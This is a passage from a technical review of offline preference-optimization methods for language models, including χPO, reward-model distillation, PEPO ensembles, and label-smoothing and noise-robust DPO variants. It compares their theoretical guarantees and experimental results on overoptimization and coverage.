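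They also note that plugging the cap into an all-policy bound gives a worse result than the theorem. The overrating of π̂ would then be of order √(V/(βn)). Choosing β to balance this against the bias βC^π* gives a regret that shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Cutting the regret to a tenth would then take 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

These answers successfully defend the theorem, but they are less reassuring about neural networks, for which nobody removes the offending policies. The paper is inconsistent about how easy it would be to remove them. The main text says that V "can be measured and directly controlled", for instance by clipping, but an appendix says that bounding V may be impractical because it requires checking every pair of responses for every policy.

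The clipping in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset, so it does not impose the limit. In the three-response example, with R = 1, β = 0.1 and one comparison in which a beats b, the χPO loss reaches its minimum once a's implicit reward exceeds b's by 2. A policy that gives a probability of 0.01 to a, 0.99 to c and almost nothing to b can meet that condition. As in DPO, c does not appear in the loss, so the loss alone does not exclude this policy. Requiring V = 2 would exclude it, because its implicit rewards span a range of 3.6.

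RPO's likelihood term excludes that policy because it gives response a so little probability. The two methods have different weak points. RPO's proof relies on convexity, while χPO's protection for responses outside the data comes from the limit on the policy class. If response c's reference probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, a limit of V = 3.6 would keep its probability under the policy below 4%, but without a limit the loss would let it rise to any level.

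Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage method that does not need V. It fits an explicit reward model, which developers can easily clip to the range from 0 to R, and then optimizes the policy with a chi-squared penalty in which

π/(π_ref + ηπ)

replaces the ratio π/π_ref. For a small positive η, this quantity can never exceed 1/η, so no single response can dominate an estimate of the penalty. The method has a similar single-policy guarantee, with extra terms for the number of unlabelled prompts and for imperfect optimization. It gives up DPO's main convenience, though, because the model has to generate responses during training.

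### Ratios of whole responses

For a language model, χPO's loss uses the probability ratio of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. The theorem still applies because it treats a response as a single choice, but the numbers become extreme. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. With β = 0.05, DPO assigns this change an implicit reward of 0.5, while χPO assigns it 865.

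The cap is tight. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy can make no response more than 21 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For a 200-token response, that is an average increase of at most 1.5% per token. DPO-trained models can far exceed this cap. The summarization model in Song and colleagues' experiments had a KL divergence of 69 from its reference policy. The log-ratio on its own responses therefore averaged 69, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10³⁰.

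Huang and colleagues report that the ratios sometimes made training unstable. Their code therefore uses a modified link function,

exp( clip[α log z] ) + γ log z,

and clips the exponent to the range from −88 to 20. The lower limit avoids numerical underflow, since e^(−88) is close to the smallest number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic handles well. The upper limit lets the first term grow to about 485 million. Beyond it, that term stops contributing to the gradient, and only the logarithm remains, as in DPO. This limit is far above the theoretical cap of 21, so it stabilizes the arithmetic but does not enforce the assumption about V.

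The exponent α matters more. With α = 1, the formula is the chi-squared link function, apart from the clipping. With α = ¼, the first term is the fourth root of the ratio, which is easier to optimize and corresponds to a penalty stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared. The researchers used a small search to choose between these two values, and between γ = 0.1 and γ = 1. Their table of settings lists 1.25 and 2, which match 1 + α. If that is what the table reports, five of the six combinations of β and training length in their summarization experiments used the fourth root, and only one used the link function from the theorem.

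By the same argument as before, the fourth root raises the cap on the ratio to (1 + R/β)⁴, or about 194,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.05. This is far below the KL limit of 485 million but far above the earlier cap of 21. Huang and colleagues say that the weaker penalty also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate in n, but they do not write out the proof.

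## Can disagreement among several models supply the caution?

χPO treats distance from the reference policy as its measure of uncertainty, which makes sense only if that policy produced the data. Another way to find out where the data are thin is to train several models and see where they disagree. Models that fit the same comparisons equally well can still differ about a response that few comparisons test, and a cautious learner can then act on the lowest estimate. Researchers have tried this with a set of reward models and with a set of policies.

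### Copying a reward model into the policy

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the separate reward model that DPO removed. They fit a reward model r to the preference data, then train the policy until its implicit reward matches r. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the distillation loss is

[ (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))) ]².

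Training remains almost as simple as it is in DPO. A developer can compute all the rewards in advance, and the policy doesn't have to generate text. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, since nobody needs it after training.

The squared distillation loss gives the policy a finite target, which DPO lacks when one response has won every comparison with another. A reward model assigns the two responses a finite difference in reward, and the loss pushes the policy back if it overshoots that difference.

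The pairs need no preference labels, so they can include responses that no annotator has compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every combination of possible responses, the policy with the lowest loss is the one RLHF would find with the same reward model. The three-response example shows why this coverage matters. Suppose the reward model is exactly right and β = 0.1. Distilling on the pair (a, b) alone makes a 148 times as likely as b but, like DPO, doesn't constrain the probability of c. Adding pairs that include c raises the probability of a to 99.3%. But if the reward model overrates c, the distilled policy will give c too much probability.

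### The worst case over a set of reward models

To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues use a set S of plausible ones and score each policy by its smallest improvement over the reference policy:

score(π) = min over r in S of { average of r under π − average of r under π_ref } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A small set of reward models may contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a very large set keeps the policy close to the reference policy because at least one model will penalize almost any change.

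As in the derivation of RPO, the next step swaps "max-min" for "min-max". For a fixed r, the best attainable score is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), where π_r is the optimal policy for r. The rule is therefore to find the reward function in S whose optimal policy is closest to the reference policy. Relaxing this into a training loss gives

min over r in S of (distillation loss for r) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

All the caution comes from the KL term, which is, up to a constant, RPO's likelihood term with the reference policy as the baseline. The minimum over S only lets the policy follow whichever reward model it already matches best. In practice, Fisch and colleagues take that minimum separately for each small batch of examples.

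The swap is not valid for a finite list of reward models, because such a list is not convex. For example, let S contain the two reward functions from the second prompt in Huang and colleagues' counterexample to DPO+SFT. These functions disagree about two rare responses. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the best policy scores 0.15, but the rule has to return the optimal policy for one of the two functions. Either of those policies scores −0.53, which is worse than the reference policy's score of zero.

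With a single reward model, the argument does work if the policy can be any distribution over responses. The KL term then protects against every reward function whose differences between responses are close enough, on average, to those under r, and that set is convex. So the theory supports the single-model version better than the ensemble. Fisch and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for either version.

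### Tests on data with a length bias

Their main experiments test whether these losses help when the preference data are misleading. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, relabelled every pair with it, and later used it to score the trained policies. Under the oracle's labels, the longer summary won 61% of the time. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets, and trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets whose length biases also ranged from 20% to 80%.

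When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). The ensemble generally did best in these cases, but a single distilled reward model did best when the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time. Adding the KL term to ordinary DPO gave no advantage over distillation, which suggests that distillation accounts for much of the gain.

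The ensemble's success also depended on knowing what was wrong with the data. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models that the researchers had deliberately built to favour long ones. Several models help only if their errors differ in a way that matters for the task, and the researchers saw no gain from an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run.

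Without an artificial bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, the single distilled model in 65.6%, and DPO in 64.2%. When the ensemble was compared directly with DPO, it won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose which checkpoints to evaluate, so these results don't show whether distillation keeps quality from declining late in training.

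### Keeping what every policy supports

Barla and colleagues use an ensemble of policies and need no reward model. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), has three steps.

1. Split the preference pairs into L parts of equal size.
2. On each part, train a separate low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared frozen model. The loss is −log σ(gap + λ), where "gap" is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.
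3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

A positive λ lets a policy fit a label with a smaller gap. In the theory, λ depends on how often the two responses were compared. If one response beats another in three of four comparisons, the usual estimate of the gap is log 3, or 1.10. The shift is meant to train the policy as if the response had won three of six, which gives a gap of zero. The shift fades as comparisons accumulate. In the language-model experiments, λ was a constant 0.1, and changing it made little difference.

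The third step follows from taking the lowest of the L implicit rewards for each response and solving the usual KL-regularized objective with that reward. The reference policy cancels, leaving the minimum of the L probabilities. (The full formula first multiplies each policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the prompt, to put the implicit rewards on a common scale.)

Suppose two members disagree about response c in the three-response example:

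| | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Member 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Lower of the two | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | |
| Rescaled policy | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Member 1's mistake nearly disappears, even though nobody knew in advance which member was wrong. If both members had given c a probability of 0.49, the mistake would have remained.

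### Generating a response

Rejection sampling avoids the need to rescale over all possible responses, which is impossible for a language model. One member of the ensemble proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the proposer's own. In the table, the sampler would accept 56% of proposals.

Acceptance is much rarer for long responses. If two members' next-token probabilities overlap by 95% at every position, their overlap on a 200-token response can be as low as 0.004%. Barla and colleagues found that acceptance fell towards zero as training went on. Generating and judging answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 took about 80 hours on one GPU, even with a limit of about 16 attempts per answer. A milder rule, which uses the members' average probability minus a multiple of their standard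 deviation, cut the time to about four hours. The guarantee for this rule requires a multiple of √(L − 1), but 0.1 worked better in practice.

For most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues instead took the minimum over members one token at a time, which takes little compute because a model can list every possible next token. The same evaluation then took about 75 minutes. They describe this version as even more pessimistic, because its reward estimates are never higher than those for whole responses. However, rescaling the probabilities after each token can undo the caution. Suppose two members both start with token A or token B with equal probability, agree on everything after A, and overlap by 10% after B. Taking the minimum over whole responses gives a response that starts with B about 9% of the time, while taking it token by token does so half the time. Barla and colleagues' bound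 for the token-level version also contains an estimation error that they don't bound.

Either way, PEPO needs all L adapters to generate an answer. This takes little extra memory, since each adapter adds only about 0.5–1.5% more parameters. But no single checkpoint represents the final policy, so developers cannot continue training from one, and Barla and colleagues recommend PEPO only as the last training step. By contrast, Fisch and colleagues' method produces a single ordinary model.

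### The theorem and the number of members

PEPO's theorem covers the tabular setting, with P prompts and A possible responses, where a policy can set each probability separately. It bounds the shortfall in KL-regularized value, J_β, against any comparator π*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ min{ √(C^π* · K/n), C_max · K/(βn) }, where K = e^R · P · A² · log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors and powers of R. Here C_max is the largest ratio of π* to π_data for any response. The bound includes no coverage coefficient for the learned policy, and it holds without any knowledge of π_data or C^π*. For a given shortfall, the data needed grow in proportion to C^π*. RPO and χPO need data in proportion to at least its square unless the developer can tune them to the comparator.

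The theorem sets L to (7/2) · log(PA²/δ), rounded up. For any two responses, each member's adjusted win rate has at least a one-in-four chance of falling below the true one, so by a result about repeated trials, the chance that all L adjusted rates are too high is at most e^(−2L/7). The chosen L makes this chance small enough to cover every prompt and pair of responses at once. Increasing L further weakens the guarantee on estimation error, because each member gets only 1/L of the data and the bound on the squared error grows like L². Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest L that ensures pessimism.

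The formula gives far more ensemble members than work in practice. In a synthetic problem with one prompt and 20 responses, it gives L = 32 members for δ = 0.05, but L = 3 performed best in tests. For 60,000 prompts and 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it gives about 14,600 members, while the language-model experiments used two to four.

### How far the proof reaches

A tabular learner transfers nothing from one prompt to another, so the bound grows with the number of prompts, P. The version of UltraFeedback that Barla and colleagues used has one preference pair per prompt, so P equals the number of pairs, n. The two cancel in the bound, and collecting more data of this kind doesn't improve it. Even with only four possible responses per prompt, PA²/n would be 16, while the first part of the bound must fall below R to be informative. For real text, A² is around 10¹⁸⁰⁰.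 Barla and colleagues suggest that their good experimental results may mean the tabular setting is accurate enough for practical training. But if PEPO works on such data, it must be because the models generalize across prompts and responses, which the theorem excludes.

The proof also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same two responses are split evenly among the L parts. When a comparison occurs only once, only one member trains on it. The factor that puts implicit rewards on a common scale has a similar problem, because it averages over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. There are no such responses when each prompt has only one pair, or for a new user's prompt.

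A more serious gap concerns responses that appear in no comparison. Suppose the data in the three-response example compare a with b any number of times but never include c. As with DPO, all L members could then put 99% of their probability on c and still minimize their losses, and the policy based on the minimum over members would also put 99% on c. Response a would have a coverage coefficient of about 2, so by the theorem the regret should vanish as n grows, but this policy's average true reward would be only 0.01. According to the printed proof, the members' preferences are arbitrary for pairs missing from their data, but its later steps treat responses that appear in no comparison as if they had the lowest possible implicit reward.

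The shift λ causes another difficulty because the proof needs cautious estimates of both a's lead over b and b's lead over a. A single policy has only one gap between the two, so shifting a's lead down by λ shifts b's lead up by the same amount.

A tabular learner could close the first gap by giving zero probability to any response without comparisons, but for a language model this would exclude almost every response it might write. PEPO's protection for unseen responses therefore depends on its members extrapolating differently, even though they share the same frozen model and start from the same reference policy. Experiments can test whether they do, and Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's win rates levelled off where DPO's fell.

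### Penalizing each response separately

An ensemble or a formula can also supply a penalty for each response. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) assumes that each estimated reward is within κ(x, y) of the true one. The worst-case reward function is then the estimate minus κ for every policy, so the derivation doesn't need to swap "max" and "min". The resulting policy is the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by e^(−κ/β) and the results rescaled so that they sum to 1. A developer could make this adjustment without retraining.

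They compute κ from a graph whose points are responses and whose links are comparisons. A response with few links to the others gets a large penalty. The theorem requires a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons joins any two responses. This condition is essential because if c has no links, the formula gives it a penalty of zero while a and b still get positive ones, so the reweighting would favour the response with no data.

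In a small gridworld, Ahmed and colleagues' method earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. For the language-model test, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, they replaced κ with a score based on how clearly the model separated the chosen response from the rejected one. Preference accuracy stayed at 58%, and the gap in log-probability rose from 22.0 to as much as 23.1. They did not measure the quality of generated answers.

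Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, take the penalty u from the spread of scores among five reward models. Subtracting u from the reward changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( gap + u(y_w) − u(y_l) ).

An uncertain chosen response then needs a smaller gap, but if both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel. Another version, meant to avoid this, multiplies the reward by e^(−u/τ), where τ controls the strength of the penalty. Its effect depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons cannot determine. For example, uncertainty raises a reward of −1 towards zero. Neither loss directly penalizes responses outside the training pairs.

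The multiplicative version did best in their experiments with GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model. Its answers to 500 test prompts had an average reward of 0.099 at the best penalty strength, compared with −0.001 for DPO and −0.026 for the SFT model, with standard errors of about 0.011. The same reward models produced both the penalties and these scores, and they ranked only 67% of held-out comparisons correctly.

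## Does label smoothing protect against overoptimization or only against wrong labels?

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note to handle preference data in which some labels may be wrong. It keeps the model's confidence in each comparison from increasing without limit, so it might also seem to prevent overoptimization. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it as a single training setting, off by default, so it is easy to try.

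Wrong labels and missing coverage are separate problems. In the three-response example, the one label (a beats b) is correct, yet DPO can put nearly all its probability on c, the worst response. Conversely, annotators could compare every pair of responses but mislabel some. More comparisons of a with b average out random mistakes but provide no information about c.

### A finite target for each comparison

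Let g be the gap for a preference pair, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The DPO loss is −log σ(g). Mitchell assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε, below one half. cDPO therefore gives the label as recorded a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the loss as

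L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

This is label smoothing, a common technique in classification. Since −log σ(−g) equals −log σ(g) + g, the loss simplifies to

L_cDPO = −log σ(g) + εg.

So cDPO is DPO plus a penalty on the gap. The slope of this loss is ε − σ(−g), which is zero when σ(g) = 1 − ε, or

g = log((1 − ε)/ε).

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses grows. cDPO's loss is lowest at a finite target gap and rises beyond it, so training shrinks the gap when the model is overconfident. With a smoothing rate of ε = 0.1, the target gap is log 9, or about 2.2, at which the model predicts that the chosen response wins 90% of the time.

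Identity preference optimization (IPO), a baseline in several of the experiments above, also has a finite target, but its target is not based on an error rate. Its loss is (g/β − 1/(2β))², so the target gap is always 1/2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. cDPO has the same target when ε is about 0.38.

With enough data, randomly flipping labels at rate ε has the same effect on IPO as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. If one response wins a share q of its comparisons with another, IPO's target for g is (2q − 1)/2, and the flips multiply 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε on average. The learned policy therefore stays closer to the reference model, but the sign of each target does not change.

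### What the target leaves open

The reference policy in the three-response example gives a and b equal probability. The target odds of a over b after the single comparison are then:

| β | cDPO with ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | 148 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ |

At β = 0.1, cDPO's target is odds of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. In practice, this is no different from DPO's infinite odds, because nobody would ever see the model produce b.

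Neither loss constrains the probability of c. A policy that gives a 1% of the probability, b about three parts in a trillion and c the rest minimizes the cDPO loss exactly. So does a policy that gives almost all of the probability to a. The first policy has an average true reward of 0.01, and the second has an average of 1. The penalty εg depends only on the ratio between a and b, so unlike RPO's likelihood term, it cannot distinguish the two policies.

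A finite target is also weak protection against a misleading label on a pair that appears only once, because the label still determines which response training favours and ε determines only how far training goes. If b had won the comparison, cDPO would aim for odds of 3.5 billion to one in b's favour.

cDPO does change how long training keeps widening the gap between the two responses in a pair. DPO's update has weight s = σ(−g), which shrinks but never reaches zero, while cDPO's weight is s − ε. With ε = 0.1, cDPO's weight starts at 0.4 instead of 0.5, falls to half of DPO's when the model predicts an 80% preference, and reaches zero at 90%. Smaller updates on the training pairs could reduce drift in the probabilities of other responses. This effect is indirect, similar to stopping early on pairs the model has already learned, and nothing in it directs probability towards good responses.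 It may also come late. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen response must exceed that of the rejected one by 22 before the weight reaches zero.

### Undoing the effect of random flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that cDPO trained on noisy labels does not recover what DPO would learn from clean ones. When labels are wrong at rate ε, the DPO loss averages to −log σ(g) + εg, where g is measured in the direction of the correct label. This equals the cDPO loss on clean labels, so random flips already smooth the labels and cDPO smooths them a second time.

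Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the effect instead:

L_rDPO = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(g) + ε log σ(−g) ] / (1 − 2ε) = −log σ(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε).

This loss is unbiased because its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The term 1 − 2ε appears because flips shrink the average of g by that factor, so the correction has to be larger to compensate.

Suppose one response truly wins 90% of its comparisons with another, and ε is 0.1. With unlimited data, the methods learn the following:

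| Method | Predicted win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO, flipped labels | 82% | 1.52 |
| cDPO, flipped labels | 76% | 1.13 |
| rDPO, flipped labels | 90% | 2.20 |

All four favour the better response. rDPO is the most accurate on flipped labels, and cDPO is the most cautious.

On small samples, rDPO can be more aggressive than DPO. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's update weight s, so the weight never falls below 0.125 for ε = 0.1, or below 2 for ε = 0.4. For a pair that appears once, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows. In a dataset with one comparison per prompt, something other than the loss therefore has to stop the gap from growing, such as a short training run or, in the theorem, a limit on the size of the parameters.

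The theorem for rDPO covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalization. If the comparisons test every feature direction, the regret against the optimal policy is at most of order

√(κd/n) / (1 − 2ε),

times a factor that depends on β and the range of the implicit rewards. The amount of data needed therefore grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)². An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as much data as clean labels, and one of 40% requires 25 times as much. At 50% the labels carry no information.

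κ compares how widely a policy's features vary with how widely the reference policy's do, and takes the worst case over every policy in the class. This makes the result an all-policy guarantee. Setting ε to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO with the same κ, so correcting the labels does nothing to relax the coverage requirement. If the reference policy's responses never vary in some direction, κ has no finite bound, however clean the labels are. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows ε. For neural networks, the researchers' bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not vanish as n grows.

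### Movie reviews and dialogue

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on writing positive movie reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, generated four continuations for each opening, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average reward of the generated reviews.

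| Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels, while cDPO ended below ordinary DPO. Excessive caution could explain cDPO's result. If it used the true ε of 0.4, the two rounds of smoothing would give it a target win rate of only 52% for the better review, which is barely a preference. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then ran reinforcement learning. The final reward was 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 without it, compared with 0.94 for their unbiased loss.

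The clean-label column is the most relevant to overoptimization. DPO stayed at 0.99 there, so there was no decline for any method to prevent. The flipped labels caused the drop in the next column.

The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogue data with no added flips. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it gave rDPO its best accuracy, then used the same value for cDPO, which puts cDPO at some disadvantage. They measured how much each final model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improved on the SFT model's. With GPT-2-large, the improvement was 22.2% for DPO, 18.3% for cDPO and 24.3% for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B, it was 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%.

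### Finding the labels that are wrong

Real preference data seem to contain many questionable labels. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies reporting rates of 20–40% for both human and AI annotators. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) found substantial noise in Anthropic's data, and removing the suspected mislabels improved results for several training methods. But some disagreement is normal, since under the Bradley-Terry model the worse response wins some comparisons even when no one makes a mistake.

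Most newer methods try to work out which labels are wrong. One route is to use the exact likelihood of the recorded label when errors occur at rate ε:

−log[ (1 − ε) σ(g) + ε σ(−g) ].

cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this expression, and the two behave differently in training. With ε = 0.1, the update weights are:

| Model's prediction that the chosen response wins | 1% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
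| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.09 |
| rDPO | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When a partly trained model strongly contradicts a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Such labels have almost no effect on training with the exact likelihood, but they affect cDPO nearly as strongly as DPO. However, cDPO is better at limiting confidence, because the exact likelihood has no finite target and, like DPO, keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

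*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact likelihood with a separate ε for each pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts each ε from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. If the predicted ε exceeds one half, the update reverses direction. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between computing the probability that each label is correct and training on labels weighted by those probabilities. For DPO, this gives the same update as the exact likelihood, with one ε per annotator instead of one per pair.

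Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B for one pass over the data and compared its answers with those of the SFT model. On HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses differ more, flips did severe damage. The figures are win rates:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 34.1% | 57.0% | 82.8% | 88.9% |
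| 40% | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |

Label smoothing can help with wrong labels, though FA-DPO helped far more here. The setup favours FA-DPO, because the labels to flip were chosen using a model of the same form as FA-DPO's error predictor.

The results on UltraFeedback were less clear. DPO's win rate fell from 67.0% with no added label flips to 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped, then rose to 64.4% with 40% flipped. At 40%, cDPO won 67.1% of comparisons although its implicit reward ranked only 54% of clean test pairs correctly, so accuracy on preference pairs is again a poor guide to the quality of answers. This also limits what we can conclude from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where smoothing made almost no difference to accuracy with 40% of labels flipped (55.3% for cDPO and 55.2% for DPO). That paper's method, Dr. DPO, guards against unreliable pairs through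 worst-case reweighting and scored 58.8%.

Other methods remove or reweight suspicious pairs.

- ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out uncertain examples, according to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), which itself learns a weight for each example.
- *CompassDPO* (2026), which first appeared under the name wDPO, uses the implicit reward margin to control how unreliable comparisons affect each batch.
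- *PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes reversed labels from pairs in which neither response is clearly better.
- Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reduce the weight of a comparison only when the model contradicts it. In their simulations, this gave a lower average estimation error than DPO or the noise corrections they tested.
- Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They remove or downweight the pairs with the most influence on training, and bound how far an attack can then move a log-linear policy.

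All of these methods change how much the model learns from its training pairs, but a response that appears in none of those pairs has no label to correct or reweight.

### Pessimism about labels alone

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning, because its method, DPO-PRO, trains against a worst case. Each pair comes with an estimated win probability q, for example from several annotators. DPO-PRO allows the true probability to lie anywhere within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, and its loss uses the value in that range that is worst for the current model.

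With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the range runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, and the target gap falls from 2.2 to 1.4. With the same ρ and q = 0.6, the range includes 0.5, so the best gap is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. An ordinary yes-or-no label has q = 1, which shrinks the range to a single point and leaves DPO unchanged unless the developer smooths the labels first.

This worst case covers only the labels. Kim and colleagues treat the prompts and responses as reliable, and argue that guarding against shifts in them too makes training too conservative. Their choice is reasonable for noisy annotation, but it excludes the uncertainty that causes overoptimization in the three-response example.

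The results for DPO-PRO are also mixed. In one experiment, Phi-3-mini was trained on UltraFeedback for one pass and a reward model scored its answers. With clean labels, the best DPO-PRO setting won 32.6% of comparisons with the chosen responses, against 29.8% for DPO. With 30% noise, DPO won 28.2% and the best DPO-PRO setting 27.8%, which contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO led at every noise level. With 60% noise, DPO-PRO led by 24.1% to 21.8%, but most labels are wrong at that level, so a method can do better by learning less from them. In a second task, designing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with 30% noise. Noise should not help this much, so the result probably reflects an unstable experiment.

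### Evidence from clean labels

Quality can fall without any annotation errors, as it did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, where the gold reward model supplied the labels. To test whether smoothing prevents this, researchers would need to keep the labels correct, train until DPO's quality falls, and check whether cDPO can train longer before its quality falls.

None of the comparisons above does this. The IMDb experiment tracked generated text during training on clean labels, but DPO's performance did not decline. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses training that stops after a limited number of steps, which is more realistic than assuming convergence, but it studies how performance falls as noise increases.

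Cao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison without deliberately flipped labels, though their data may contain natural errors. They added label smoothing to DPO, IPO and two other losses, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each. Smoothing raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four, with an average gain of about 0.1 percentage points across all eight. For DPO, it raised the rate from 28.5% to 29.7% on Mistral and from 40.8% to 41.3% on Llama.

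RE-PO did better, reaching 35.5% and 44.1% with DPO. Some of the Mistral gain may come from tuning, since seven other settings scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, but all seven beat ordinary DPO. RE-PO also raised the Llama model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators. These end-of-training scores suggest that estimating which labels to trust can improve a model, but they do not show whether its quality would fall more slowly if training continued.

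## Are the coverage assumptions realistic for language models?

The guarantees for RPO, χPO and PEPO all weaken as the comparator policy's coverage coefficient C grows, so their value for language models depends on how large C is for real text. They also rely on assumptions about the data, the network and the annotators that real training often violates.

### The coefficient for a whole answer

Suppose a policy always gives the same 200-token answer to a prompt, and the reference policy gives that answer an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. Each token then has a typical probability of about 61%, but the whole answer has a probability of e^(−100). Because the policy has only one response, C is the reciprocal of that probability, e^100 or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large for any dataset to make a bound containing C informative.

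Much of this number comes from requiring one exact wording. If a policy instead gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, its coefficient C is 1 divided by the share of the reference policy's answers that are good. If one answer in ten is good, C is 10. If the reference policy solves a maths problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it has a coefficient of at least a million.

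Best-of-N sampling gives a similar result. It draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can return a given answer only if one of the N draws produced it, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and C is at most N. If no two answers have the same reward, C is exactly N²/(2N − 1). The table assumes that the selection uses the true reward.

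| N | C | Chance of beating a fresh reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 80% |
| 16 | 8.3 | 94% |
| 64 | 32 | 98% |

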